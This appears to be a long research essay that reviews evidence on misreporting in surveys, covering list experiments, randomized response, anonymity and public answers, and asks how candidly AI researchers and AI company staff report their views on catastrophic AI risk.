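Rosenfeld and colleagues then compared the estimates with the official result. The direct question considerably underestimated the vote against the measure. All three indirect methods came closer, with the least bias in randomized response and the endorsement experiment.

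The Mississippi result is the best evidence that indirect questions can work on a contested moral issue in a democracy. But ballots are secret, so the team could check only totals, which makes the evidence weaker than it looks. The London list experiment came closer to the truth in total but made more mistakes about individuals, and nobody can tell whether something similar happened in Mississippi. Nonresponse bias may also explain part of the error.

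A Dutch-led team under Peter van der Heijden had individual records showing that everyone in its sample had committed social security fraud. Only 25% admitted this face to face and 19% on a computer. Two versions of randomized response raised the figure to 43% and 49%, a large improvement that still missed more than half of the fraud.

When a sample contains only offenders, an indirect method can look better than it is, because every extra yes counts as a success, even from people who misunderstood the instructions. In Uganda, randomized response raised the share of noncompliant firms counted as noncompliant from 15% to 35%, but it also raised the share of compliant firms wrongly counted as noncompliant from 5% to 27%. The difference between the two kinds of firm was 10 points with the direct question and 8 points with randomized response, so the more private method was slightly worse at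 telling them apart.

Other tests of randomized response against individual records have mixed results. Randomized response increased admissions of drunk driving from 54% to 65% and of bankruptcy from 71% to 100%, in samples of about 60 people. It made almost no difference for criminal convictions (60% versus 58%) or unemployment benefits (85% versus 87%).

In experiments by Leslie John and colleagues, randomized response made estimates much less accurate. People graded their own tests. Among those later asked directly whether they had cheated, 61% had and 27% admitted it. Among those asked through randomized response, 55% had cheated, but the estimate was 3%. In another experiment, on lying about one's location, the estimate was minus 26%, which can happen when people refuse to say yes even though the chance device requires it. John and colleagues found that the elaborate procedure made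 the question seem more sensitive, which probably made people more wary.

### How large errors fit with small average gaps

A high false negative rate affects the total less when the behavior is rare. Smoking in pregnancy and not voting are both uncommon in Norway, so denials lower the survey estimates of both by only 2 or 3 points. The error is large only when the behavior is both common and usually denied, as with tax evasion in Kampala (34 points) or cheating in the prediction game (22 points).

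Studies with records and list experiments also cover different subjects. Governments keep records of things they want to control, so studies with records deal largely with acts that someone can punish. List experiments cover such acts too, but also many attitudes, such as views on immigration or same-sex marriage, where a true answer would do the respondent much less harm. Neither kind of study uses a representative sample of sensitive questions, so their averages were unlikely to match.

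The gap between direct and indirect answers is also an unreliable measure of the true error. In Uganda the gap was 11 points, but the true underreporting was 34 points. In New Zealand the gap was about 6 points, close to the 7-point average in earlier list experiments on turnout, but the true error was about 1.5 points. No standard factor could convert the pooled averages into true errors, since the gap was about a third of the true error in one case and nearly four times the true error in the other.

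### Opinions have no record

None of these checks is possible for an opinion, because no record shows who really thinks that AI could cause a catastrophe. A secret ballot, as in Mississippi, comes closest, because people can act on their opinion without anyone watching. But it gives only a total, and there has to be a vote on the right question.

People's actions are a poor substitute for a record of their beliefs, since actions depend on much else. An engineer who stays at an AI company may be unworried, may need the salary, or may be very worried and think they can do more good from the inside. Opinions also come in degrees. Someone who privately puts the chance of disaster at 20% but tells a survey 10% has misreported their view, but they haven't given the opposite of the true answer, as a nonvoter who claims to have voted has done.

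So we don't know the false negative rate for alarm about AI or for doubts about the danger, and the rates in the first table range from 8% to 90%. Both opinions are legal to hold, so nonvoters and smokers, roughly a fifth to a third of whom hid the truth, are a more natural comparison than tax evaders. But employees who fear their employer may behave more like the businesses in Kampala.

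## Does answering anonymously already remove most of the bias?

An employee who thinks their AI company's work is dangerous might say nothing in meetings, tell a confidential survey that they are somewhat worried, and privately be very worried. So there are three things to keep apart: what people say in public, what they tell researchers who promise not to reveal it, and what they believe. Suppose that 60% of a company's staff believe the work is dangerous, 55% say so in a confidential survey and 15% say so in public. The total gap then has two parts:

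belief − public statement = (belief − confidential answer) + (confidential answer − public statement)

60 − 15 = (60 − 55) + (55 − 15)

A list experiment compares two ways of asking within the same survey, so at best it measures the 5 points. It can't measure the other 40, because nobody in a list experiment has to speak publicly. A small gap in list experiments is therefore no evidence that people speak freely at work, and if many do stay silent there, that isn't evidence that they lie in surveys.

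The four conditions for misreporting explain why bias can be small in a confidential survey even when it is large in public statements. When an employee speaks in public, the employer learns the answer and can act on it. In a confidential survey the employer probably can't learn it, so an employee who trusts the researchers has little to fear from being honest. The remaining sources of bias are the interviewer, if there is one, and the respondent's self-image. A list experiment can reveal only the bias left in an ordinary survey despite this protection.

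People can also keep quiet in public, which Morales and Samahita distinguish from misstating one's view. Most people who take a survey answer the question, but few employees make public statements about their company's risks. In the example, the 85% who don't speak up haven't denied anything, and many may be busy or uninterested rather than afraid. So the gap between confidential answers and public statements can be large even without much fear.

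### From an interviewer to a private screen

In some list experiments, a stranger asked respondents the direct question in their own home, while in others respondents answered it alone at a computer. If answering alone makes people much more honest, the gaps between direct answers and list estimates in face-to-face surveys would exaggerate the bias in an online survey of AI researchers.

Tourangeau and Yan (2007) concluded in their review, *Sensitive Questions in Surveys*, that misreporting is common and depends largely on whether respondents have something embarrassing to report and on how researchers ask. Gnambs and Kaspar (2014), in *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, cite one of the review's main figures: across seven studies, the share of people who reported using illegal drugs was typically 1.3 times as high when they filled in the questionnaire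 themselves as when an interviewer asked.

That improvement may still leave most of the bias in place. Blair and colleagues cite the same review as finding that 30% to 70% of people with clinically confirmed drug use underreported it. Suppose that 20% of a population uses a drug and half of the users deny it to an interviewer, so the interviewer finds 10%. Self-completion would raise that by 30%, to 13%, recovering 3 of the 10 missing points. If only 30% of users deny it, self-completion recovers about 4 of the 6 missing points, and if 70% deny it, about 2 of 14. This calculation is rough, because the two figures come from different studies and some of the denials may have been on self-completed forms. On these numbers, removing the interviewer eliminates most of the bias only if the bias was fairly mild to begin with.

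A Norwegian experiment found a similar partial improvement. During the 2019 local elections, Kleven and Bergseteren randomly assigned people to a phone interview or a web questionnaire. Bursztyn and colleagues report that 4.2% of respondents overreported voting by phone and 2.8% did so on the web, a third less. The opposite error, voters saying they hadn't voted, was 0.3% in both. The web questionnaire therefore apparently reduced lying without adding confusion, whereas list experiments and randomized response often reduce lying only by adding confusion.

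Part of the Norwegian difference could still come from who took part. If fewer nonvoters completed the web version, fewer people had a reason to lie about voting. *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* (2008) points out that most comparisons of survey methods have no records to check answers against, so researchers can't separate a difference in honesty from a difference in who responded.

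Some people still lie when no interviewer is involved. In the self-completed New Zealand and London surveys, more than a quarter of the nonvoters claimed to have voted.

### Computers and paper

Gnambs and Kaspar compared surveys completed on paper with surveys completed on a computer, both without an interviewer asking the questions. They pooled 460 comparisons from 48 samples totaling about 125,000 people, and included only anonymous surveys. On average, the share of people reporting a sensitive behavior was 1.19 times as high on a computer as on paper, with a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 1.3. If 10% admitted something on paper, about 12% would admit it on a computer.

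The ratio was 1.29 for sexual behavior and 1.17 for alcohol, tobacco and drugs. It was 1.14 for delinquency and 1.07 for being a victim of abuse or attempting suicide, but neither of these was clearly different from 1. Computers had a larger advantage for more sensitive behaviors and when people answered individually instead of in a group.

Everyone in these studies was formally anonymous, so the result suggests that some people who answered on paper still held back. They may have worried that someone nearby would see the form. This interpretation is uncertain because the analysis assumes that higher reports are more accurate, the samples were mostly young Americans, and the surveys ran between 1991 and 2010, when people's familiarity with computers was changing fast.

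The difference practically disappears on less sensitive subjects. In *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires* (2017), Gnambs and Kaspar pooled studies of personality, psychological problems and social desirability scales, which measure how readily people describe themselves in flattering terms. The average effect of using a computer instead of paper was 0.01. Laupper cites this meta-analysis and an earlier one by Dodou and de Winter (2014) as evidence that social desirability scores are the same on the web as in other self-completed surveys.

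These results are compatible. Someone who exaggerates how considerate they are probably isn't afraid that anyone will read the form, so more privacy changes little, whereas a teenager who uses cocaine may well be afraid. For most members of the public, a question about AI risk seems closer to the personality questions, so we should expect little difference between one private format and another. An employee who worries about their job is more like the teenager, so more privacy could change their answer.

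### Why the list experiments can't settle it

As mentioned earlier, the survey method was too closely tied to the subject for Blair and colleagues to isolate its effect. Their supplementary materials show how closely, for the 105 experiments on the main subjects:

| Subject | Online or other self-completed | In person | Telephone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote buying | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Support for authoritarian regimes | 1 | 20 | 0 |
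| Opposition to authoritarian regimes | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| Turnout | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Racial prejudice | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Religious prejudice | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Anti-gay prejudice | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Acceptance of gay people | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Interviewers were present in 46 of the 53 experiments on vote buying and authoritarian regimes, where the gaps are large. People answered alone in 34 of the 42 experiments on prejudice, where the gaps are close to zero. This could be because answering alone removes most of the bias, or because people have more to fear from admitting that they sold their vote than from admitting a prejudice. Turnout is the only subject with experiments of all three kinds, and its ten noisy experiments are too few to separate the effects.

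Answering alone at a computer doesn't always remove most of the bias. Respondents to the Chinese surveys from 2020 answered online, and the gaps in support for Xi Jinping were still 25 to 30 points. Undercounting on the longer list may explain some of that, but people who think the state can read their answers have little reason to feel safer without an interviewer in the room.

### Promises of anonymity

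A promise of anonymity helps only if respondents believe it. Bursztyn and colleagues compare such promises to what economists call cheap talk, because a researcher who intended to break the promise could make it just as easily. Gnambs and Kaspar cite a 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues in which people's answers depended on whether they believed a human was watching, not on whether one was.

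Respondents have some good reasons to doubt that an anonymous survey is really anonymous. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks such as surveys, gave its workers ID codes that looked anonymous but could reveal who they were. Latanya Sweeney showed in 2000 that postal code, sex and date of birth together are enough to identify 87% of Americans. In a small profession, employer, job title and years of experience might also be enough, so an AI researcher asked for all three could reasonably wonder how anonymous the survey is.

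Direct evidence on promises of anonymity is limited. Bursztyn and colleagues, citing a review by Tourangeau and Yan, report that people seem more willing to admit drug use or tax evasion when researchers assure them of anonymity. In a 2012 study, Barmettler and colleagues varied whether the experimenter could tell who had made which choice in three economic games about sharing money and trust. They found no significant effect on what people did, though we may not learn much about survey answers from such games.

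A strong promise of anonymity can also backfire. In 1999 the economist George Loewenstein suggested that emphasizing privacy may alert people to a danger they hadn't thought of, which may lead them to skip the question or answer defensively. The best evidence for this is Leslie John and colleagues' finding, mentioned earlier, that randomized response made people warier. People can also understand the method without trusting it. In each of Elisabeth Coutts and Ben Jann's randomized response groups, more than 79% said they had completely understood the instructions, but fewer than 23% trusted that the method made them completely anonymous.

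Anonymity may also make people less careful. Bursztyn and colleagues raise this possibility for the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to give to another. If nobody can see the choice, people might give less because they feel free to be selfish, but they might also choose randomly or oddly because nobody will ask them about it. In that case, a change in answers under anonymity would be poor evidence that people were being more honest.

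Most of the evidence for backfiring comes from complicated procedures and laboratory games, so it doesn't show that an ordinary sentence about confidentiality does harm. Bursztyn and colleagues recommend not emphasizing anonymity so much that respondents take it as a warning. In a survey of AI staff, not asking for job titles might help more than adding a second paragraph of assurances.

### When other people will see the answer

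Some researchers have measured the other part of the gap by telling a random half of participants that others will see their answers. The most detailed of these experiments is in Braghieri's *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* (2024). It involved 1,699 undergraduates at UC Santa Barbara and UC San Diego, in three waves between 2019 and 2023.

Students rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with a series of political statements. Braghieri told the private group that other students would see only the overall results and that nobody, including the research team, would match answers to people. The public group read that about 200 fellow students would see their individual answers. They also read that they didn't need to give their names because the university's laboratory already had them. In the 2023 wave, the screen then displayed the student's first and last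 name, according to the registered plan, *PC 3* (Braghieri 2023).

Braghieri had asked other students beforehand which answers were more acceptable on campus. The table gives results from the appendix to Braghieri's article for the eight sensitive statements included in all three waves. The last column shows how far Democrats' private answers in 2023 were from those of independents and Republicans.

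| Topic of the statement | Shift toward the acceptable answer in public | Standard error | Private difference between political groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial microaggressions | 0.33 | 0.12 | 1.51 |
| Confederate statues | 0.25 | 0.14 | 2.15 |
| Reparations for slavery | 0.23 | 0.14 | 2.01 |
| Blackface at Halloween | 0.23 | 0.12 | 1.71 |
| Trigger warnings | 0.21 | 0.13 | 1.43 |
| Preferred pronouns | 0.18 | 0.15 | 2.31 |
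| Sexual harassment training | 0.16 | 0.10 | 1.13 |
| Illegal immigration | 0.11 | 0.13 | 2.22 |

Every shift is in the expected direction, and students showed no such shift on harmless topics such as import tariffs and school uniforms. But the shifts are small, averaging 0.21 points on the 0–10 scale, about an eighth of the average difference between the political groups.

Braghieri's 2021 draft, which covers only the first wave, reported a much larger shift of about half a point, or 0.24 standard deviations. The two later waves must have averaged only about 0.15 points to bring the overall figure down that much, even though the last one showed students their names. The first wave had about 320 students, and small studies tend to overestimate the effects they detect. The draft also reports that about 30% of the private group, answering an open question, found it acceptable to disrupt controversial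 speakers' talks. Being in the public group raised that share by around 10 percentage points.

The average shift understates how much public answers can mislead, because some students adjusted their answers much more than others. In the 2023 wave, if you used only the answers to the sensitive statements to tell a Democrat from a student who isn't one, you would be right about 82% of the time with private answers and 75% with public ones, compared with 50% from guessing. In *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, a summary for Braghieri's university, Orlando puts the overall loss of information at 30% to 50%.

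Independents and Republicans adjusted their public answers more than Democrats did, which made the students' views look more alike than they were. When Braghieri asked a separate group of students to interpret their peers' public answers, and didn't mention social pressure, they tended to take the answers as sincere.

In *Narratives of Migration and Political Polarization*, Levi, Bayerlein and colleagues studied a representative sample of 1,226 Germans and found that people on the left and in the center were especially likely to avoid endorsing anti-migration narratives in public. They may have had more to lose among their friends than people on the right did. Doubts about AI risk may likewise be hardest to express for people whose friends and colleagues all take the danger seriously.

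How much people hide also depends on what they think others believe. In *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020), Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and Stefano Fiorin offered Americans a bonus if they authorized a donation to an anti-immigration organization. According to Fiorin's dissertation, people were significantly less likely to accept if they expected the surveyor to observe their decision. The difference disappeared when participants came to see Donald Trump as more popular, either through information from the researchers or because he had won the 2016 election. A gap between public and private views can therefore close quickly without anyone changing their mind.

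### Comparing the two gaps

Braghieri's results are on a 0–10 scale, so we have to convert them to compare them with list experiments. The shifts are between 0.05 and 0.13 standard deviations, which would change the result of a yes-or-no question that divides students evenly by roughly 2 to 5 percentage points. The average gap between direct and indirect questions is about 6 to 9 points. So telling students that their peers would see their answers changed those answers no more, and probably less, than switching from a direct question to a list typically does.

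This is surprising if we expect people to be far less honest in public than in a survey. One explanation is that participants had little to fear from the two hundred students who might see their names in a spreadsheet, since those students couldn't fire them. Some may not have believed that their names would be attached. Participants also had to answer, while in ordinary life someone with an unpopular opinion can change the subject. And list experiments include subjects such as dictatorship and vote buying, where respondents risk more than disapproval on campus.

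The private answers may have been biased too. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that public answers give an upper limit on socially desirable responding, but private answers can still be well above the lower limit if people are protecting their self-image. The difference between Braghieri's two groups would not include any pretense common to both.

The experiment is therefore probably weak evidence about the public statements of AI company staff. Some employees have signed open letters anonymously, but one who criticizes their company under their own name does so in front of people who control their salary and may control their next job. No experiment here measures the gap under that kind of pressure, where it could easily be several times larger than among students.

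Confidential surveys can reveal a lot when people misjudge each other's views. Young men in Saudi Arabia underestimated how many of their peers supported women working outside the home, according to a 2020 study summarized in Braghieri's draft. When researchers told them the true level of support, married men became more willing to let their wives take a job. A survey was enough to correct the false impression these men had formed of one another in ordinary conversation.

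## Do scientists and other experts misreport as much as the public?

Most list experiments sample the general public, but AI researchers and AI company staff are highly educated and mostly work in a small professional world. Education could make answers more accurate, because educated people may find it easier to follow complicated instructions and to believe that a well-run survey is anonymous. It could also make answers less accurate, because they may know better which answer looks good and have more of a reputation to lose.

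The evidence on this comes mainly from researchers answering questions about scientific misconduct and students answering questions about cheating.

### Researchers on their own misconduct

*Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors* (Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in all fields in the Netherlands. A market research company emailed 63,778 invitations, so the team never handled anyone's address, and 6,813 people completed the questionnaire. Randomized response takes longer than an ordinary question, so the team used it only for the two most sensitive questions: whether the respondent had made up data or results in the past three years (fabrication) or had manipulated research materials, data or results (falsification).

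Gopalakrishna and colleagues estimated rates of 4.3% for fabrication, 4.2% for falsification and 8.3% for at least one of the two (95% interval 6.2% to 10.3%). Earlier surveys had mostly found 2% to 3%. The team suggests that its figures may be more valid because it used randomized response.

That's possible, but the survey didn't ask anyone directly about fabrication or falsification, so we can't calculate a gap. The team did ask directly about eleven lesser offenses, such as leaving a study's flaws out of the published article. 51% reported frequently engaging in at least one, also well above the 13% to 33% in other surveys. Randomized response can't explain that increase. The team points to differences in how surveys define and count these practices, which could have raised the misconduct figures as well.

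The misconduct estimates are also hard to reconcile with one another. If 4.3% fabricated data, 4.2% falsified it and 8.3% did at least one, then only about 0.2% did both, yet people who make up data are probably fairly likely to manipulate it too. Among arts and humanities scholars, the estimate for "at least one" (8.4%) exceeds the sum of the other two (6.8%), which is impossible for the true rates. Randomized response is noisy enough that chance could produce both oddities, but they are a reason not to take the estimates too literally.

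*Academic Economists Behaving Badly* (List, Bailey and Euzent, 2001) surveyed economists at the 1998 meetings of the American Economic Association. According to Necker (2014), 4.5% admitted falsifying data. Gopalakrishna and colleagues cite a randomized response study with the same figure and only 140 respondents, which is apparently this one. With that sample size, even a direct question would have a standard error of nearly 2 percentage points, and randomized response increases it. List and colleagues found that another kind of misconduct, which included taking over graduate students' research and adding undeserving co-authors, was more common.

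### Three ways of asking the same academics

To measure a gap, researchers have to ask similar people the same question in different ways. Jerke, Johann and colleagues (2020), in *Handle with Care*, did this in a web survey of 15,972 academics in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, with a response rate of 11%. They randomly assigned people to direct questions, the crosswise model, or the short or long version of a list.

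About two-thirds of respondents said they would feel uncomfortable admitting to one item, submitting the same results to two or more journals without saying so. About 95% said the same of the other item, intentionally manipulating data to confirm a research question.

| Item | Direct question | List experiment | Crosswise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same results to several journals | 3.0% | 2.2% | minus 7.1% |
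| Manipulated data | 1.5% | minus 3.3% | 9.0% |
| Standard errors, in points | 0.3 | 1.7 to 2.0 | 2.5 |

If academics were hiding misconduct and the indirect methods worked, both indirect estimates in each row should be higher than the direct one, but only one of the four is. On the data manipulation item, a researcher who used the crosswise model would have reported that five in six offenders lie when asked directly. With a list experiment, the same researcher would have got a negative estimate of the share of offenders.

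Careless answering doesn't explain the pattern. Random answers pull crosswise estimates toward 50%, so if everyone was honest, about 15% of respondents answering at random would turn 1.5% into 9%. But the same respondents also answered the other crosswise question, where that much random answering should have produced an estimate of around 10%, and the actual estimate was minus 7%.

The negative estimate probably has more to do with the harmless question. In a pretest, the usual question about somebody's birthday made academics suspicious, so the team replaced it with a statement about having attended more than four conferences in the past year. The share of academics who had done that was unknown, so the team asked a separate group, and 33.25% said they had.

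If nobody had submitted the same results twice, the other 66.75% should have said that the two statements matched. The published estimate implies that about 69% did. With these proportions, the crosswise formula triples any excess over 66.75%, so 2.4 points become 7. The published standard error also appears to treat the 33.25% as exact. If that figure came from about 3,000 people, allowing for its uncertainty would raise the standard error to about 3.6 points, and the estimate would be barely distinguishable from zero.

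The list estimate for submitting the same results twice is the most informative figure here. Taken at face value, it rules out underreporting of more than about 2.5 points. But so few academics do this that even widespread lying about it would hardly show in the estimate.

So a small gap for misconduct doesn't show that the gap would be small for an opinion many researchers hold. Misconduct can also end a career, so people have a much stronger reason to lie about it than about most opinions. Jerke and colleagues suggest that misconduct may be too sensitive for any way of asking about it to get honest answers.

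### Do educated people hide more?

In Schnell and Thomas's crosswise meta-analysis, the average gap was about 5 points, and gaps were smaller in samples of the general population than in special groups such as students. They attribute this difference to education, but the two kinds of samples also differ in other ways.

The result could mean that educated people have more to hide, or hide it more. It could also mean that they follow the instructions better, so the method works on them and fails on everyone else.

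The second reading has a problem, because if people who misunderstand the instructions answer at random, they make the gap for a rare trait larger. Suppose 5% of people have done something and all of them would admit it. If 5% of students answer at random, the crosswise estimate for students is about 7%. If 15% of the public answer at random, the estimate for the public is about 12%. The public would then show a larger gap than students, which is the opposite of what Schnell and Thomas found.

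That reading could still hold if confused people favor one answer instead of choosing at random. Someone who always picks "the statements match" lowers the estimate, at least with the usual birthday question. If 10% of the public did this, the estimate in the example would fall from 5% to about zero, and the method would seem to find nothing in the general population. *Puzzling Answers to Crosswise Questions* (Walzenbach and Hinz, 2022) does report five experiments within a general population survey in which the crosswise model never verifiably reduced social desirability bias. But that would also happen if the respondents had little to hide.

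Respondents can also follow the instructions for an indirect question without trusting that it protects them. Jerke, Johann and colleagues (2019), in *Too sophisticated even for highly educated survey respondents*, interviewed 19 academics in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland about how they thought through indirect questions on academic misconduct. Most understood what to do, but many didn't see how the method worked, and those who understood it better were no more likely to answer honestly. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but if academics don't see why a format protects them, it's doubtful that students admit more because they understand the protection.

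The idea that educated people hide more isn't well supported either. Researchers have often used the crosswise model to ask students about plagiarism, which a university can punish. Students may have larger gaps because of what they are asked, and members of the public might conceal just as much if their employer could fire them for their answers. To separate the effect of education from that of the subject, researchers would have to ask the same questions of people who have different levels of education but similar amounts to lose.

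The academics in the three-country survey provide a partial test of whether education reliably produces larger crosswise gaps, since they are about as educated as respondents get. If it did, for whatever reason, both of their crosswise estimates should have been well above their direct answers, but one was 7 points above and the other was 10 points below.

### Students and AI use

A much-quoted study seems to show that students greatly underreport their use of AI. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI Use*, asked 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago about their own use and that of their peers. About 60% said they used AI, but they put the figure for their peers at about 90%. Imas told Chicago Booth Review (*Why Students Lie About Using AI*, 2025) that students most often reported using AI zero to one day a week themselves, while their median answer for others was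 four to five days.

The idea behind this kind of indirect question is that people who won't admit to something have no reason to conceal it about others. The University of Chicago's account of the study, *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use*, argues that the two figures should be about equal because every respondent is also somebody's peer. Imas thinks the true figure is near 90% but acknowledges that there are no records to check it against.

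But the two figures will be equal only if students know how much their peers use AI. They see ChatGPT open on other people's laptops, and they don't notice the students who aren't using it. The Hechinger Report, an education news site, points out that students often overestimate how much their peers drink, take drugs and have casual sex. If 60% of students use AI and their peers believe that 90% do, the two figures will differ by 30 points even if every student answers honestly.

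The wording could produce a gap even if students were honest and well informed. According to The Hechinger Report, 90% of respondents said they believed the average student used AI. If 60% of students use it, the typical student is a user, so everyone should answer yes. The 90% would then be the share of respondents who think most students use AI, rather than the share of students who use it. This objection doesn't apply to the question about days per week, but students overestimating how often their peers use AI could still explain that difference.

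Ling and colleagues tried to find the cause of the gap by asking 98 undergraduates to explain it in a second survey. They mostly mentioned shame, for example that admitting to AI use makes a student look lazy or unable to do the work. These answers are good evidence that students see a stigma, but weaker evidence that it caused the gap, because the students were again guessing about other people. One student thought a small group of heavy users had given everyone else the wrong impression.

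*Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025) reports a different result from a survey of students at Middlebury College in Vermont in the winter of 2024–25. Among the 474 students who answered the questions about peers, 62.0% said they used AI at least occasionally, and on average they guessed that 64.5% of their peers used it regularly. The two questions differ slightly, since one was about schoolwork only, but there is no sign of a 30-point gap.

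Contractor and Reyes also cite a Dartmouth College survey by Bruce Sacerdote and M. Parris-Bacon that asked students about separate uses of AI. Few people disapprove of using AI to explain difficult concepts, and 66.4% of students said they frequently did this. Students estimated that 72.3% of their peers did. For drafting essays, 17.0% said they frequently used AI, and students estimated that 63.4% of their peers did.

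Students hiding their own AI use could produce this pattern, but so could students overestimating their peers' use after hearing many stories about cheating. If hiding explained the whole difference for essays, nearly three-quarters of the students who frequently draft them with AI would be denying it. That is far higher than the share of nonvoters in New Zealand and London who claimed to have voted, and close to the share of tax evaders in Uganda who denied evading. Overestimating peers probably explains a good part of the difference.

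A list experiment avoids this problem because people answer only about themselves. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) ran one in May 2023 with 1,386 undergraduates at Thai Nguyen University in Vietnam. The estimated share who had cheated with ChatGPT was almost three times the share who admitted it when asked directly.

With about 460 students in each group and a typical list, the list estimate would have a standard error of around 6 points, so the true ratio could be much lower or higher. These students had good reason to be careful, because their own schools sent the survey and a second offense could get them expelled. Employees of an AI company would be in a similar position if the company surveyed them about whether its work is dangerous.

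Students seem more willing to talk about their AI use when the person asking can't punish them. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) interviewed 19 computing students, most of whom told the interviewers that they hid their AI use from classmates and instructors, for example by dimming their screens. In *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), a small pilot study, about a third of the students who had generated code with AI admitted to plagiarism in an anonymous survey, but only one of the 15 invited to an interview accepted. Both studies are too small to give reliable rates, but they fit the earlier distinction between what people say in public and what they say in confidence.

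### From conduct to opinions

All of these studies are about what people have done, while the question about AI risk is about what people think. There is much less evidence on whether experts misreport their opinions. *Who Said or What Said* reports a randomized online experiment in which 2,425 economists in 19 countries evaluated statements from prominent figures. The experiment was designed to detect ideological bias in the economists' views, which is different from misreporting, because an economist whose judgment depends on ideology may still report that judgment honestly.

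Surveys that ask academics whether they keep their views to themselves would help only a little, because they measure silence in public, not false answers to researchers.

Scientists' opinions are probably somewhat safer to report than their misconduct, since universities don't investigate professors for their views on AI. This is less reassuring for AI company staff, because their employers may care a great deal about what they think. The managers and owners in Kampala who knew most about their firms' taxes still mostly denied breaking the rules, so people who know a subject well don't always answer candidly about it.

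Expertise alone is therefore a poor reason to move the estimate for AI risk away from the pooled average of 6 to 9 points. The academics' results are too inconsistent to justify lowering it. The students' results don't justify raising it because, apart from one noisy list experiment, they are easy to explain without assuming that anyone lied. Together, the results do justify a wider range around the estimate for experts than for the public, since almost none of the experiments behind the average sampled people like these academics and students.

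## What have AI researchers and AI company staff said about risk, in surveys and in public?

The two largest surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other, mostly because they asked different questions. In one, about 40% gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing something as bad as human extinction. In the other, 3% named existential risk, meaning extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, as their main worry. The gap doesn't imply that anyone lied, but neither survey included an indirect question, so neither can show whether researchers were holding anything back.

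### The probability of extinction

The higher figure comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group. In October 2023 the group contacted about 20,000 people who had recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and it paid those who took part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of the 2,778 people who responded.

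Each respondent got one of three questions about how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Everyone also got a question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, where the worst option was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods gives the wordings and the typical answers:

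| What respondents estimated | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | 5% |
| The same outcome because humans can't control advanced AI | 10% |
| The same outcome from AI advances within 100 years | 5% |
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% |

Taken literally, the numbers in the second row don't make sense, because extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the difference probably comes from the wording.

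The share who gave at least a 10% chance also ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the question. That 13-point spread is larger than the average gap of 6 to 9 points between direct questions and list experiments. Question wording is therefore at least as big a concern as honesty when using this survey to estimate how worried researchers are.

About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

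It's also unclear how seriously to take a stated 5%. In a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, which AI Impacts discusses, people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than with the usual format. AI Impacts replies that this has happened only once, and that someone who means 0.0001% would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%. That seems right, but it doesn't show which format better reflects what people believe.

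Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says that inside AI companies, a 10% risk of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Outsiders interpret the figure as they would a 10% risk from a plane or a drug. An employee who says "10%" and seems calm may therefore not be hiding anything.

These answers are now three years old. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024 but had not published the results by March 2026, when the creator of a bet on the prediction market site Manifold extended its deadline to wait for them.

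### One main worry

The 3% comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at University College London. In June and July 2024, the team emailed 99,516 people who had written recent AI papers, and it analyzed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it in their own words. The team sorted each answer into up to three of about 50 categories.

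No worry dominated. The most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%.

That category is narrower than it sounds, because related concerns were counted separately. Another 4.0% worried about alignment and control, or whether AI will do what people want. Smaller groups mentioned superintelligent or sentient AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). One answer in the last group was about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, which is close to what AI Impacts asked about. The five categories add up to 12%, but the share worried about a catastrophe is probably lower, because one answer could belong to several categories and not everyone who worries about control is thinking of a catastrophe.

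So broader categories could turn 3% into perhaps 10%, still far below 40%. The rest of the difference comes from asking people to name only one worry. Suppose every researcher gives extinction a 10% chance and thinks AI is almost certain to flood the internet with misinformation. They could all reasonably name misinformation as their main worry, and existential risk would then score 0% on the open question even though 100% of researchers give extinction at least a 10% chance.

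A survey of the American public shows the same split within individuals. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters gave the first answer but not the second, so more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction didn't treat AI as a top issue. (They were ranking AI against issues such as the cost of living, so the comparison isn't exact.)

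Experts who can rate each risk separately can report serious worry about several. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who rated 24 risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if AI development continues as usual. A catastrophe could be much less severe than extinction, since $100 billion in losses was enough. But the result shows that a question can miss many serious worries when it lets people name only one. In the AI Impacts survey, too, more than half of respondents thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern.

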